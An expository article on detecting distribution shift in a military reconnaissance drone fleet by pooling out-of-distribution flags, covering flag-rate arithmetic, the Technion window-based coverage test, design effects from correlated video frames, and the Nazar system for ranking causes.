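# Using novelty flags from a military fleet to detect distribution shift

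## What a novelty flag is and what a fleet's flag rate measures

A novelty flag is a mark that a fielded AI system puts on an input when the input looks unlike its training data. Some systems answer flagged inputs anyway, while others abstain, giving no answer. The flag rate is the number of flagged inputs divided by the total number processed, for a stated group of units over a stated period. An armed force that runs the same model on many vehicles could pool their flags and watch for a rise in the rate, which might reveal a change in conditions across a theater, the region in which a campaign takes place.

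### From one image to a central log

A fleet of sixty reconnaissance drones might all run the same image-recognition model. Suppose one of them photographs a vehicle half hidden under a tarpaulin. The model gives a number to each kind of object it can name, and the numbers add up to one. Here they are 0.55 for a truck, 0.30 for an armored carrier and 0.15 for a bus. The largest number is the model's top confidence. A small program that runs alongside the model, called the detector, flags any image whose top confidence is below a fixed cut-off of 0.9, so it flags this one. The drone stores a short record of the event and sends it to a central log when it next has a radio link.

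Hao, Karayanni and colleagues (2023) built this path for civilian mobile devices in *Nazar*, with the same default cut-off of 0.9. Each log entry holds the detector's result, the device's identity and location, the time and the model version. The devices also upload a small sample of the inputs, 1% by default. A military flag log would also need to record the unit and the mission, and to include entries for unflagged images so that the flag rate has a denominator.

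Every detector of this kind computes a score that grows as the input looks stranger, and raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such detectors, write this rule as S(x) ≥ λ, where S(x) is the score of input x and λ is the threshold. A low top confidence indicates a strange input, so the score is one minus the confidence, and the cut-off of 0.9 becomes a threshold of 0.1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) introduced top confidence as a baseline for this job in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also warned that it is misleading on its own, since a network can be confident about an image that it gets wrong.

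Other detectors measure distance. Before the model names an object it converts the image into a long list of numbers, and the detector can check how far that list lies from the nearest one among a set of reference images. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, used this method on radar pictures of ten classes of target. Most of them work in US Navy and Air Force laboratories, and their figures are the closest public ones to a military flag rate. They trained the model on simulated pictures with noise added, and placed the threshold so that about 1% of the reference pictures lay beyond it. Across four versions of the model, the detector then flagged:

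- 1.3% to 1.6% of the simulated, noisy pictures
- 16% to 32% of real radar pictures taken from similar angles
- 82% to 96% of real pictures taken from a much higher angle

Setting a threshold this way lets engineers choose the false-positive rate, the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags by mistake, but the hit rate, the share of truly novel inputs that it flags, depends on how strange those inputs are. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect using AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random novel image a stranger score than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. On a large photograph collection, top confidence reached 85% for novel images that were easy to tell apart from the familiar ones and 76% for those that were hard.

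Aerial images gave a similar result. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained a model on one image collection and tested it on another. The model's top confidence score separated the two collections with an AUROC of 72%. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the shifted images, the detector also flagged 83% of the familiar ones, so a single flag is weak evidence of a shift. Statistical tests on batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better, which is one reason to look at many flags together.

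### Why operators count flags

Distribution shift is a change in the kinds of input a model receives, compared with a reference set or period. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software library for checking machine-learning data, treats it as a planning assumption for any system with a long service life, because seasons change, sensors degrade, missions evolve and new vehicle variants appear. Shift can make a model less accurate. Almansour and Tonguz's smallest model classified 98% of scenes correctly in the collection it was trained on and 84% in a second collection.

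The direct way to discover such a loss is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, but these are usually unavailable because nobody checks most of the vehicles that a drone photographs in person. Civilian operators have the same problem because users do not label their own data, as Hao and colleagues point out. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes measures of shift as a stand-in for accuracy where labels are unavailable. Sending every image home for inspection is not practical either. A photograph may take up several megabytes and a log entry a few hundred bytes, so a drone on a slow or jammed link can report every flag but hardly any pictures.

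Flags are easy to collect and need no labels, but they measure unfamiliarity, and an unfamiliar input may do no harm. Rainey and colleagues also ran their detector on the simulated radar pictures without the added noise. It flagged between 48% and 92% of them, depending on the version of the model, while the model still named 91% to 99% of the targets correctly. A fleet commander who read that flag rate as an error rate would have grounded a system that was working well. Only a harmful shift, one that lowers accuracy, calls for a repair, and the flag rate alone cannot distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

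### The flag-rate formula

Suppose that the fleet processes 10,000 images in a week. Let π be the share of them that are novel, s the hit rate and f the false-positive rate. There are 10,000π novel images, of which the detector flags a share s, and 10,000(1 − π) familiar ones, of which it flags a share f. Adding the two groups of flags and dividing by 10,000 gives the flag rate r:

r = πs + (1 − π)f

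Suppose the detector catches 60% of novel images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. In an ordinary week, the fleet collects 10,000 images, and 2% of them are novel. The detector flags 120 of the 200 novel images and 490 of the 9,800 familiar ones, so the flag rate is 6.1%. Then the adversary brings in new equipment, and the novel share rises to 10%. The detector flags 600 of the 1,000 novel images and 450 of the 9,000 familiar ones, so the flag rate rises to 10.5%.

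The same equation, rearranged, is r = f + π(s − f). With no novel images, the flag rate equals the false-positive rate, and each additional percentage point of novelty adds only s − f, here 0.55 of a point. In this example, a fivefold increase in novelty less than doubles the flag rate, and in the ordinary week four flags in five fall on familiar images. The example's detector, with a hit rate of 60% at 5% false positives, is also almost certainly better than top confidence was on Almansour and Tonguz's aerial scenes. With a hit rate of 20%, the same arrival of new equipment would move the flag rate from 5.3% to 6.5%, which an operator could easily miss.

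The flag rate can also rise while novelty stays at 2%, if the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 9.5%, perhaps because dust has scratched the lenses. If the hit rate stays the same, the detector flags the same 120 novel images as before and about 930 familiar ones. The total is about 1,050, so the flag rate is 10.5%, the same as when the new equipment arrived.

| | Novel share π | Hit rate s | False-positive rate f | Flag rate r |
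|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 2% | 60% | 5% | 6.1% |
| New equipment | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Scratched lenses | 2% | 60% | about 9.5% | 10.5% |

A near-doubling of the false-positive rate is plausible. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used training data to set detectors to flag 10% of familiar inputs. They flagged 19.4% of fresh familiar inputs, 1.94 times the intended rate, and that multiple ranged from 1.3 to 2.2 across types of model. The inputs were ordinary images, text and documents, so the figure does not transfer directly to drones. But no fleet can avoid the cause, which is a modest difference between the training data and later data of the same kind.

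Operators also have to decide what counts as novel. Snowfall raises f if they count a snow-covered truck as familiar, and π if they count it as novel. Zhang and colleagues would count it as familiar, because they hold that a blurry picture of a dog should still count as a dog. They found that every detector had trouble with familiar objects under changed conditions. Operators have to choose a definition before they put numbers into the formula, because hit rates and false-positive rates measured under one definition are wrong under the other.

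### Running the formula backwards

What a commander wants is π, and the log supplies r. Solving the equation for π gives:

π = (r − f) / (s − f)

With r at 10.5%, s at 60% and f at 5%, the answer is 0.055 / 0.55, or 10%. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how many people have a disease from the share who test positive. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier study of the rapid test had found that it detected 94.1% of infections and gave a false positive in 3.1% of uninfected people. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%.

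The estimate's standard error is 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate, because the earlier study had tested only 32 uninfected people. A fleet would also need to know its false-positive rate f precisely, because when novelty is rare, even a small error in f can be larger than the rate of novelty being estimated.

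Edwards and colleagues name the most important condition, which is that the two rates must carry over from where they were measured to where they are used. They do not carry over in the week of the scratched lenses. An analyst who still believes that f is 5% will compute a novel share of 10% when the truth is 2%, and may report new enemy equipment that does not exist. A drop in the hit rate can make the estimate too low. Suppose that 10% of images are novel, but the new vehicles resemble the old ones and the detector catches only 30% of them. The flag rate is then 7.5%, and the formula, still using a hit rate of 60%, gives a novel share of 4.5%.

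Some errors are visible in the result. If the flag rate is 4% and f is assumed to be 5%, the estimated novel share is negative. In a small sample this could be chance, but otherwise at least one of the assumed rates is wrong. If s and f are equal, the denominator is zero and the flags carry no information about novelty. The dangerous errors are those that give a plausible answer, as in both earlier cases.

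Field conditions tend to move both rates at once. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studied streams in which the same change of weather, lighting or sensor noise affected familiar and novel inputs together, and existing detectors got worse at telling them apart. No method that uses only the unlabeled stream can fully solve this problem. Balachandran proved this by constructing two situations, one in which familiar inputs have drifted harmlessly and one in which new things have arrived that look like the odder familiar inputs. The unlabeled data are identical in both, so any procedure that works without labels must give the same response. This is a worst case, since very strange objects do stand out, but equipment that an adversary has disguised or slightly modified comes close to it.

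The remedy is to have people label a random sample of images from the field and measure s and f again. The false-positive rate is easier to measure because familiar images are plentiful. Measuring the hit rate takes a lot of labeling. In the ordinary week above, the detector misses 80 novel images among 9,390 unflagged ones, so an analyst would have to look through more than a hundred unflagged images, on average, to find each miss. Checking only the flagged images saves scarce analysts' time, but it shows only how many flags were right, not how many novel images the detector missed.

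### What can raise the rate

Several quite different events can lift a fleet's flag rate, and only some of them are changes in the theater.

| Cause | What moves in the formula | Has the theater changed? |
|---|---|---|
| New terrain, weather or season | π, f or both, depending on what counts as novel | Yes, though seasons return every year |
| New or modified adversary equipment | π, and s if it resembles older equipment | Yes |
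| A different mix of missions | The fleet-wide averages of π, s and f | Not necessarily |
| A worn, dirty or tilted sensor | f and s | No |
| New software or a changed threshold | f and s | No |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives examples of the mechanical causes: cameras that produce blurred images, mountings that degrade until they vibrate, a camera whose angle has changed, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) stresses that faults in the data path can produce the same shift as a real change in the world, and the two causes need different repairs.

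A routine software update could double a fleet's flag rate overnight with nothing new in front of the cameras. Rainey and colleagues trained four versions of the model with the same design and training data, changing only the random numbers from which training began. The detector flagged 16% of a set of real radar pictures with one version and 32% of the same set with another. Because an update can reach every drone in the same week, the rise would also look theater-wide, whereas a worn lens affects one aircraft. The log therefore has to record the software version with every entry.

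It is not publicly known how often each of these causes operates in a real military fleet, and no armed force appears to have published flag rates from fielded units. Even suitable images are scarce. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at European defense firms and research institutes, evaluates standard recognition models on 3,316 frames newly recorded in France and Norway. Only the partners in their project may use those frames. Rainey and colleagues' percentages come from a laboratory, where the researchers knew what every picture contained.

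The evidence has to come from cases, several of them civilian, that each share one part of the fleet's problem. Researchers at the Technion in Israel devised a test for whether a model abstains more often than it should. Nazar pools flags from many devices and searches for a common cause. The Pentagon's Project Maven used image recognition in regions and seasons that its developers had not trained it for, and ESSENCE, a US military disease surveillance system, must distinguish unusual rises from seasonal ones. In an Air Force test, a target-recognition model failed while remaining confident, and flags miss that kind of failure. The Navy's Project AMMO and the Defense Department's testing rules concern the decisions after an alarm about whether to retrain the model and whether to approve it again.

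## Testing whether abstentions exceed their expected rate: the Technion coverage test

The simplest test for a rise in abstentions compares their number with the number expected. Suppose a model abstains on 5% of images in ordinary conditions and processes 400 images in a day. The expected number of abstentions is 400 × 0.05, or 20. If the images are independent, the count follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95), about 4.4. A count of 32 is about 2.8 standard deviations above the expected number, and the probability of 32 or more abstentions is 0.7%. An operator who accepts a false alarm in one out of a hundred ordinary batches would therefore raise the alarm at 32 abstentions.

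Researchers call such a batch a window, and its size determines what the test can detect. If the true abstention rate rises to 8%, a window of 400 images contains 32 abstentions on average, so the operator catches the rise about half the time. A window of 40 images contains an average of 3.2 abstentions where the operator expects 2, and this difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.4. A window of 4,000 contains an average of 320 where the operator expects 200, a difference of more than eight standard deviations. The excess grows in proportion to the window size, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

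The calculation treats the 5% baseline as exact. If the baseline came from an earlier batch of only 400 images, it has its own random error. The standard deviation of the difference between the two counts is then about 6.2, so 32 abstentions are only 1.9 standard deviations above the expected number. The 0.7% also applies to a single window. An operator who repeats the test every day will eventually get false alarms, a problem that the ESSENCE surveillance system has to manage.

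### How the coverage test works

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, of the Technion and the company Deci.AI, developed a test that allows for an uncertain baseline and uses ten thresholds instead of one (*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, 2022). The test is based on coverage, the share of inputs that a model answers, so an abstention rate of 5% is a coverage of 95%.

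The model needs a confidence score for each image, and it abstains when the score is below a threshold. The researchers used one minus the entropy of the model's output. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for answer i. For the half-hidden vehicle with probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three answers. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.23.

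The next step is to find out how often the model answers in ordinary conditions. The researchers run it on a reference set of m images and record the share ĉ that it answers at a given threshold. The true coverage could be somewhat lower than ĉ, because the reference set is a sample. They therefore compute a lower bound b*, the smallest b for which

Σ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ ≤ 1 − δ, summing from j = 0 to mĉ

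The sum is the probability that a model with true coverage b would answer mĉ images or fewer. Under this rule, the true coverage lies below b* with probability less than δ. If the model answers 90.4% of the reference images, the bound is about 90.0% with 49,000 images and about 86% with 500. The construction closely resembles the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends that interval for setting cautious thresholds on models that abstain.

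The algorithm then searches for the threshold whose bound equals a target coverage, such as 90%. With 49,000 images, the search takes 16 steps. The algorithm divides the permitted error δ, set at 1%, among the steps so that the guarantee holds for all of them together. It repeats the search for ten target coverages, spaced evenly from 10% up to but not including 100%. A low target corresponds to a strict threshold, at which the model answers only the images it is most confident about. The result is ten pairs, each a threshold θⱼ and its bound bⱼ.

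Monitoring requires only those ten pairs. For each new window of k images, the program counts how many images pass each threshold, which gives ten observed coverages ĉⱼ. Where an observed coverage is at or below its bound, the program records the shortfall, and it averages the shortfalls over all ten thresholds:

V = (1/10) Σ (bⱼ − ĉⱼ), summing only over thresholds where ĉⱼ ≤ bⱼ

Suppose a window of 100 images falls short at three thresholds, by 4, 10 and 6 percentage points, and meets the other seven bounds. The shortfalls total 20 points across the ten thresholds, so V is 2 points, or 0.02.

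A t-test then checks whether V is too large to be due to chance. Each image contributes one value per threshold, so the window of 100 images yields 1,000 values, and V is their average. The value is zero at thresholds where the bound holds. Where the bound fails, the value is bⱼ for an image the model declines and bⱼ − 1 for one it answers. The t-test compares the average with the spread of the values, and the program raises an alarm if the p-value is below a chosen level.

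The procedure needs little enough computation to run on a drone. In a simulation with a million reference images, Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured a detection time of about half a millisecond, while the best rival method took 97 seconds because it went through the whole reference set each time. A drone could store the ten pairs and send back ten counts per flight.

### Results by window size

Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They randomly split 50,000 of the photographs 15 times, each time computing the bounds from 49,000 and keeping 1,000 for testing. They tested three image-recognition networks on windows of 10 to 1,000 images. To create shifts, they added noise, rotated the photographs, zoomed out or changed pixels very slightly in ways calculated to mislead the network. They also substituted photographs from two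 collections of unusual images.

They scored each method by AUROC, here the probability that a random shifted window gets a higher alarm score than a random unshifted one. These are the averages over all shifts for ResNet50, one of the three networks:

| Images in window | Coverage test | Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Average top confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 56% |
| 20 | 88% | 73% | 72% |
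| 50 | 95% | 87% | 71% |
| 100 | 93% | 89% | 77% |
| 200 | 97% | 94% | 84% |
| 500 | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. The researchers applied it to each of the network's output probabilities. The last column comes from scoring each image separately and comparing the window's average score with the reference average.

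With windows of 50 images, the coverage test scored above 90% on all three networks. With windows of 10, it scored between 78% and 89%. A score of 78% is of little practical use, because at an alarm level that let 95% of unshifted windows pass, 84% of shifted 10-image windows also passed. With 50-image windows, 17% of the shifted windows passed. From 500 images upward, the coverage test's only advantage over the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was speed.

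Averaged confidence did much better on the other two networks, scoring 98% and 99% with 1,000 images. Its failure on ResNet50 came partly from one collection, ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside the network's categories. There it scored 42% with 1,000 images, worse than guessing, while the coverage test scored 99% with 50. In the researchers' plot of one ImageNet-O window, the bound held at the threshold for 90% coverage, so the model was not abstaining more than usual. The largest shortfall was at about 40% coverage. The model still had some confidence in most images but was sure of far fewer. Averaged confidence may have missed this change because an average can stay the same when scores move toward the middle.

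A fleet that records only whether each image was flagged, using a cut-off that flags 10% of ordinary images, would have recorded no rise in flags in that window. The researchers also ran their own method with a single target coverage and found that it performed relatively poorly. A fleet could avoid this problem by logging the confidence score for every image, which takes up only a few bytes and lets analysts apply ten or a hundred thresholds later.

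The averages in the table also combine easy shifts with hard ones. Every method detected ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong, almost perfectly from 10 images. A slight zoom-out was much harder to detect. On that shift, the coverage test scored 81% with 50 images, 72% with 100, 76% with 200 and 94% with 500. A larger window should not make detection worse, so the lower scores at 100 and 200 are probably due to chance, which 15 splits are too few to average out. With 1,000 images the test separated the zoomed windows perfectly, although ResNet50 had lost less than two points of accuracy on such images, so large windows also reveal shifts that do little harm.

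### How often the test would raise a false alarm

AUROC measures how well a method ranks windows, but an operator also has to choose an alarm level. The p-value is supposed to make that choice easy, since a level of 5% should mean a false alarm in 5% of unshifted windows. There are two reasons to doubt that the false alarm rate matches the chosen level.

V can be above zero even when nothing has changed, although Bar-Shalom and colleagues expect it to be zero because all the bounds should then hold. The bounds apply to the model's true coverage, but the coverage observed in a window varies by chance. At one threshold, the model answers 90.4% of images and the bound is 90%. In a window of 50 images, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 4 points, ten times the 0.4-point margin. By the binomial formula, 53% of unshifted windows of that size would violate the bound, and about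 a third would still do so with 1,000 images. The researchers show one unshifted window of 1,000 images in which every bound held, which is consistent with both their expectation and these calculations.

The t-test accounts correctly for chance violations only if its values are independent. The 1,000 values in the example are not, because they come from only 100 images, and an image that passes a strict threshold also passes all the looser ones. If the thresholds are evenly spaced and all ten bounds fail, the true standard error of V is about 2.4 times as large as the one in the t-test. By a rough calculation, an operator who set the alarm level at 5% would get false alarms in at least a fifth of unshifted windows of 50 images. These problems do not affect the AUROC figures, which do not depend on the alarm level.

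Instead of using the t-test, a fleet's analysts can compute V for several hundred windows from a quiet period and set the alarm level at the value that only 1% of those windows exceed. They can also sort the images into bands of confidence and use a chi-square test to compare the number in each band with the number expected. Each image then counts only once, which removes the overlap between thresholds. *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty* (2024) applies a chi-square test to a measure of model uncertainty, and its users set their tolerance for false alarms through the significance level. Both methods still fail if the images within a window resemble each other, as they do in video.

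### Many frames from few flights

The ImageNet windows were random selections of unrelated photographs. A drone on a sortie (a single flight) records the same road in the same light for minutes at a time. If the model abstains on one frame, it will probably abstain on the next, and the second abstention adds little information.

Survey statisticians met this problem when they interviewed several people in each household or village. Leslie Kish's 1965 formula for the design effect, the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance of an estimate, is

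D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For a fleet, m is the number of frames per sortie and ρ is the correlation between the flags on two frames of the same sortie. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to tests of AI classifiers on texts when several texts have the same author. Standard errors grow by a factor of the square root of the design effect, D, so a D of 1.5 makes a confidence interval about 22% wider. Dividing the number of frames by D gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent frames that would carry the same information.

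Drone video can have a far larger design effect. Suppose a fleet flies 100 sorties of 300 frames each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.2, or 60.8, so the 30,000 frames carry as much information as about 490 independent ones. Suppose the flag rate then rises from 6% to 7.5%. If the frames were independent, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points and the rise would be 10.9 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The correlation increases the standard error to 1.07 points, so the rise is only 1.4 standard errors, and a rise at least that large happens by chance about one time in twelve.

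The value of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the verdict depends heavily on it:

| Correlation within a sortie | Design effect | Effective number of frames | Rise from 6% to 7.5%, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30,000 | 10.9 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | about 4,300 | 4.1 |
| 0.05 | 16.0 | about 1,880 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 60.8 | about 490 | 1.4 |

A fleet can estimate its own ρ from a quiet period if the log identifies the sortie. At a flag rate of 6%, a correlation of 0.2 gives individual sorties' flag rates a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Most flights would then produce hardly any flags, and a few would produce many. With a correlation of 0.02, the standard deviation is about 3 points.

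Longer recordings do not help much, because with 100 sorties and a ρ of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 100 / 0.2, or 500, however many frames each drone records. For the same reason, the fleet could discard nine frames in ten and still have an effective sample size of about 440. Flying more sorties raises this limit. The fleet would need about 460 sorties in total for the same rise to stand out by three standard errors.

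The correlation must be computed from the flags, because it needs to measure whether frames from the same group tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. Confidence scores contain more detail, but Noonan (2026) proved in *The Exceedance Design Effect* that using their correlation instead can give the wrong answer in either direction. Noonan scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions, grouped by the paragraph they referred to, for how likely they were to have no answer. Within a paragraph, the scores had a correlation of about zero, but whether a score was in the top tenth had a correlation of 0.064.

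A data set's effective sample size therefore also depends on which quantile is being estimated. Noonan found that 1,000 rows from a collection of documents were equivalent to about 217 independent rows for estimating the median score and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A fleet that changes its flagging threshold would have to estimate ρ again.

Flights of unequal length reduce the effective sample size further. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* follows Kish in treating the average group size as a reasonable approximation for m. Noonan shows that when ρ is positive, using the average understates the variance, because long flights contribute more pairs of similar frames. The correct m is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. If half of the 100 sorties have 100 frames and half have 500, the average is still 300, but the correct m is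 433. The design effect rises to about 87, and the effective sample size falls from 490 to about 340.

Grouping also affects the detector before deployment, when engineers set its threshold. Noonan's formula describes how far a threshold chosen from grouped data can miss its target. Suppose engineers set a threshold to flag 5% of familiar frames, using 2,000 reference frames from 20 sorties, again with a ρ of 0.2. Those frames provide about as much information as 96 independent ones. The true false-positive rate then has a standard deviation of 2.2 points around the intended 5%, so a rate of 3% or 7% would not be unusual. The formula is an approximation for large numbers of groups, so its estimate for 20 sorties is rough. Grouping also weakens the bounds in the coverage test, because their 1% error guarantee requires independent reference images.

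Analysts can avoid estimating ρ by treating each sortie as one observation. They compute a flag rate for each sortie and compare the rates from the two periods, using the spread between sorties to judge how large a difference chance could produce. If twenty drones fly through the same dust storm, however, their sorties are not independent, and the analysts have to group them by day or area.

### Aerial images and tools for defense testers

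ImageNet contains mostly everyday photographs taken from the ground. Almansour and Tonguz compared single-image detectors with window tests on aerial scenes, which are closer to what a drone records.

On the smallest network, five other single-image detectors did little better than top confidence. Their AUROCs ranged from 71% to 77%, and when set to catch 95% of the shifted images, each flagged slightly more of the familiar ones than top confidence did. The detector that measures an image's distance from the training data had the highest AUROC but was the slowest, taking 3.7 milliseconds per image compared with a quarter of a millisecond for top confidence.

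The researchers ran eight window tests from two software libraries on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved with window size, but the choice of test mattered as much. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative curves along their whole length, detected most shifted windows even with 16 images. A test based on Hellinger distance, which also measures how much two distributions differ, detected few at that size but improved as windows grew. The same test performed differently on different networks and collections, so a test that works on one set of aerial images may not work on images of another country.

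These detection rates count only the shifted windows, so they do not measure how often each test would raise an alarm on familiar scenes. A test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The two halves of the comparison are therefore not on the same scale, and the evidence that windows do better is weaker here than in the ImageNet experiments. Windows also take time to fill, and Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings. A drone that photographs one vehicle a minute needs more than an hour to collect 64 images.

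Defense testers already have software for such tests. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office funds DataEval, a free, open-source tool that works with JATIC, a suite for testing military AI. Some DataEval tests compare images directly, and others monitor a model's uncertainty. DataEval's *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection* recommends the uncertainty tests when labels are missing and users want to ignore changes that don't affect the model's answers, such as different backgrounds. It warns that these tests can miss a shift in which the model is wrong but confident, the kind of failure that occurred in the Air Force test. It also advises users to keep the reference set separate from the training set, because models are more confident about images they were trained on.

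Knowing when a shift began helps analysts look for its cause. DataEval's tutorial *Monitor shifts in operational data* added noise to the last 60% of a series of 5,823 photographs, divided the series into five consecutive parts and ran four different tests on each. All four tests raised an alarm on the last three parts and none did on the first two. The noise was artificial and began abruptly, so a gradual change of season would be harder to date. The tutorial also suggests taking a majority vote among several tests to reduce false alarms.

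Another tutorial, DataEval's *Detect drift with prediction uncertainty*, comes closer to a fleet's situation. It ran a standard model for finding objects in everyday photographs on images that drones had recorded over open water. It computed the entropy of every detection and measured how far the resulting distribution lay from that of a set of everyday photographs, using the distance between two sets of everyday photographs as a baseline. The distance was 3.43 times the baseline for the drone images and 0.20 times the baseline for a third set of everyday photographs.

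Measuring against ordinary variation is sensible because it avoids a p-value that assumes independence. The 14,021 detections in the first everyday set came from only 200 photographs, so a test that treated them as independent would have made the result look more certain than it was. But the baseline for ordinary variation is unreliable because it comes from a single pair of sets. If the developers had used the third everyday set to define it, the drone images would have been about 17 times the baseline distance away instead of 3.43 times.

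The developers also drew their everyday sets by shuffling one collection. In a fleet, shuffling would spread each sortie's frames across all the sets and understate ordinary variation. The first new batch of flights could then set off an alarm merely because it was a different batch. Analysts should instead build the baseline from many pairs of sets made up of whole sorties flown on different days, so that it includes ordinary day-to-day variation.

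## Combining flags from many devices and finding the cause: the Nazar system

A statistical test can show that flags have become more common, but not why. Nazar, the Columbia University system for civilian mobile devices, looks for the cause by comparing flagged and unflagged entries in a central log. Hao and colleagues published the design and the results below in a 2023 preprint. ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, lists an April 2025 talk on Nazar in its *Program* (2025).

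Each device adds a log entry for every image it processes, flagged or not. Nazar adds the weather by looking up the device's location in an online weather service. The researchers considered having each device run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on batches of images, which did slightly better than single-image flags when a batch held more than four images. They kept single-image flags because they saw no good rule for how long a device should wait to fill a batch, and Nazar combines the flags later, in the log.

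### Ranking causes in a five-row log

Hao and colleagues explain the method with two devices that run an app for identifying animals:

| Time | Device | Weather | Place | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:02:01 | android_42 | Clear | Helsinki | No |
| 06:02:23 | android_21 | Clear | New York | No |
| 06:04:55 | android_21 | Clear | New York | Yes |
| 08:03:32 | android_21 | Snow | New York | Yes |
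| 11:05:01 | android_42 | Snow | Helsinki | Yes |

In this example snow is the true cause, and the flag at 06:04:55 is a false positive. Nazar does not know either fact. It computes four numbers for every attribute in the log, and for every combination of up to three attributes. For snow they are:

- **Occurrence**, the share of all entries that are both snowy and flagged: 2/5, or 0.4
- **Support**, the share of flagged entries that are snowy: 2/3, or 0.67
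- **Confidence**, the share of snowy entries that are flagged: 2/2, or 1
- **Risk ratio**, the flag rate in snow divided by the flag rate without snow: 1 ÷ 1/3, or 3

"Confidence" is a data-mining term here and has nothing to do with how sure the model is of an answer. It is simply the flag rate within a group, and the rest of the calculation is easier to follow under that name:

| Attribute | Flag rate with it | Flag rate without it | Risk ratio |
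|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Snow in New York | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 2 |
| New York | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1.33 |
| Helsinki | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 |
| Clear weather | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.33 |

Nazar ranks the candidates by risk ratio and discards any that fall below one of four minimums. The defaults are 0.01 for occurrence, 0.01 for support, 0.51 for the flag rate within the group and 1.1 for the risk ratio. Eight single attributes and pairs meet all four, including New York, where the false positive occurred.

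The minimums are fixed numbers that don't account for chance. If three flags fell at random on five rows, both snowy rows would get one 30% of the time, so the ratio of 3 is weak evidence in a log this short. A longer log helps less than its number of rows suggests, because frames from the same flight resemble each other. Suppose a fleet makes 10 flights in snow and 90 in clear weather, with 300 frames per flight, and the detector flags 15% of the snowy frames and 5% of the others. The risk ratio is again 3. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 3.3 if the frames are independent, but from about 1.4 to 6.5 if flags within a flight have a correlation of 0.2. A search through hundreds of combinations will also produce some high ratios by chance, mostly in small groups, so analysts should check a suspected cause against later flights.

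The minimum flag rate of 0.51 is a more serious obstacle for a military fleet. It suits snow or fog, which affect every picture taken in them, but a new type of vehicle appears in only some pictures. Suppose 10% of the images from one sector show new enemy vehicles. A detector that caught all of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 14.5% of the sector's images. If it flagged 5% of images elsewhere, the risk ratio would be 2.9, almost as high as for snow in the example, but Nazar's default settings would discard the sector as a candidate. A fleet would have to lower this minimum and rely on the risk ratio and its confidence interval.

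### Removing redundant causes

Most of the eight candidates describe the same snowfall. Nazar's designers wanted it to repair models without waiting for a person to read the list, so it shortens the list in two steps.

Set reduction merges a narrow candidate into a broader one that contains it. "Snow in New York" is a special case of both "snow" and "New York", and Nazar merges it into "snow", which has the higher risk ratio. This leaves three broad candidates: snow, New York and the device android_21.

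The next step, which Hao and colleagues call counterfactual analysis, removes candidates that overlap without containing each other. Nazar accepts snow, the top candidate, and changes the flags on all snowy entries to "no". It then recalculates the flag rate for New York, which is now 0.33 because only one of the three entries there still has a flag. This is below the minimum of 0.51, so Nazar drops New York. It drops android_21 for the same reason, which leaves snow as the only cause.

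New York fails only because its flag rate is below the minimum. Its risk ratio is now infinite because no flags remain anywhere else. Lowering the minimum flag rate to catch new vehicles would therefore let more false positives through at this step, and the fleet would need a significance test to stop them.

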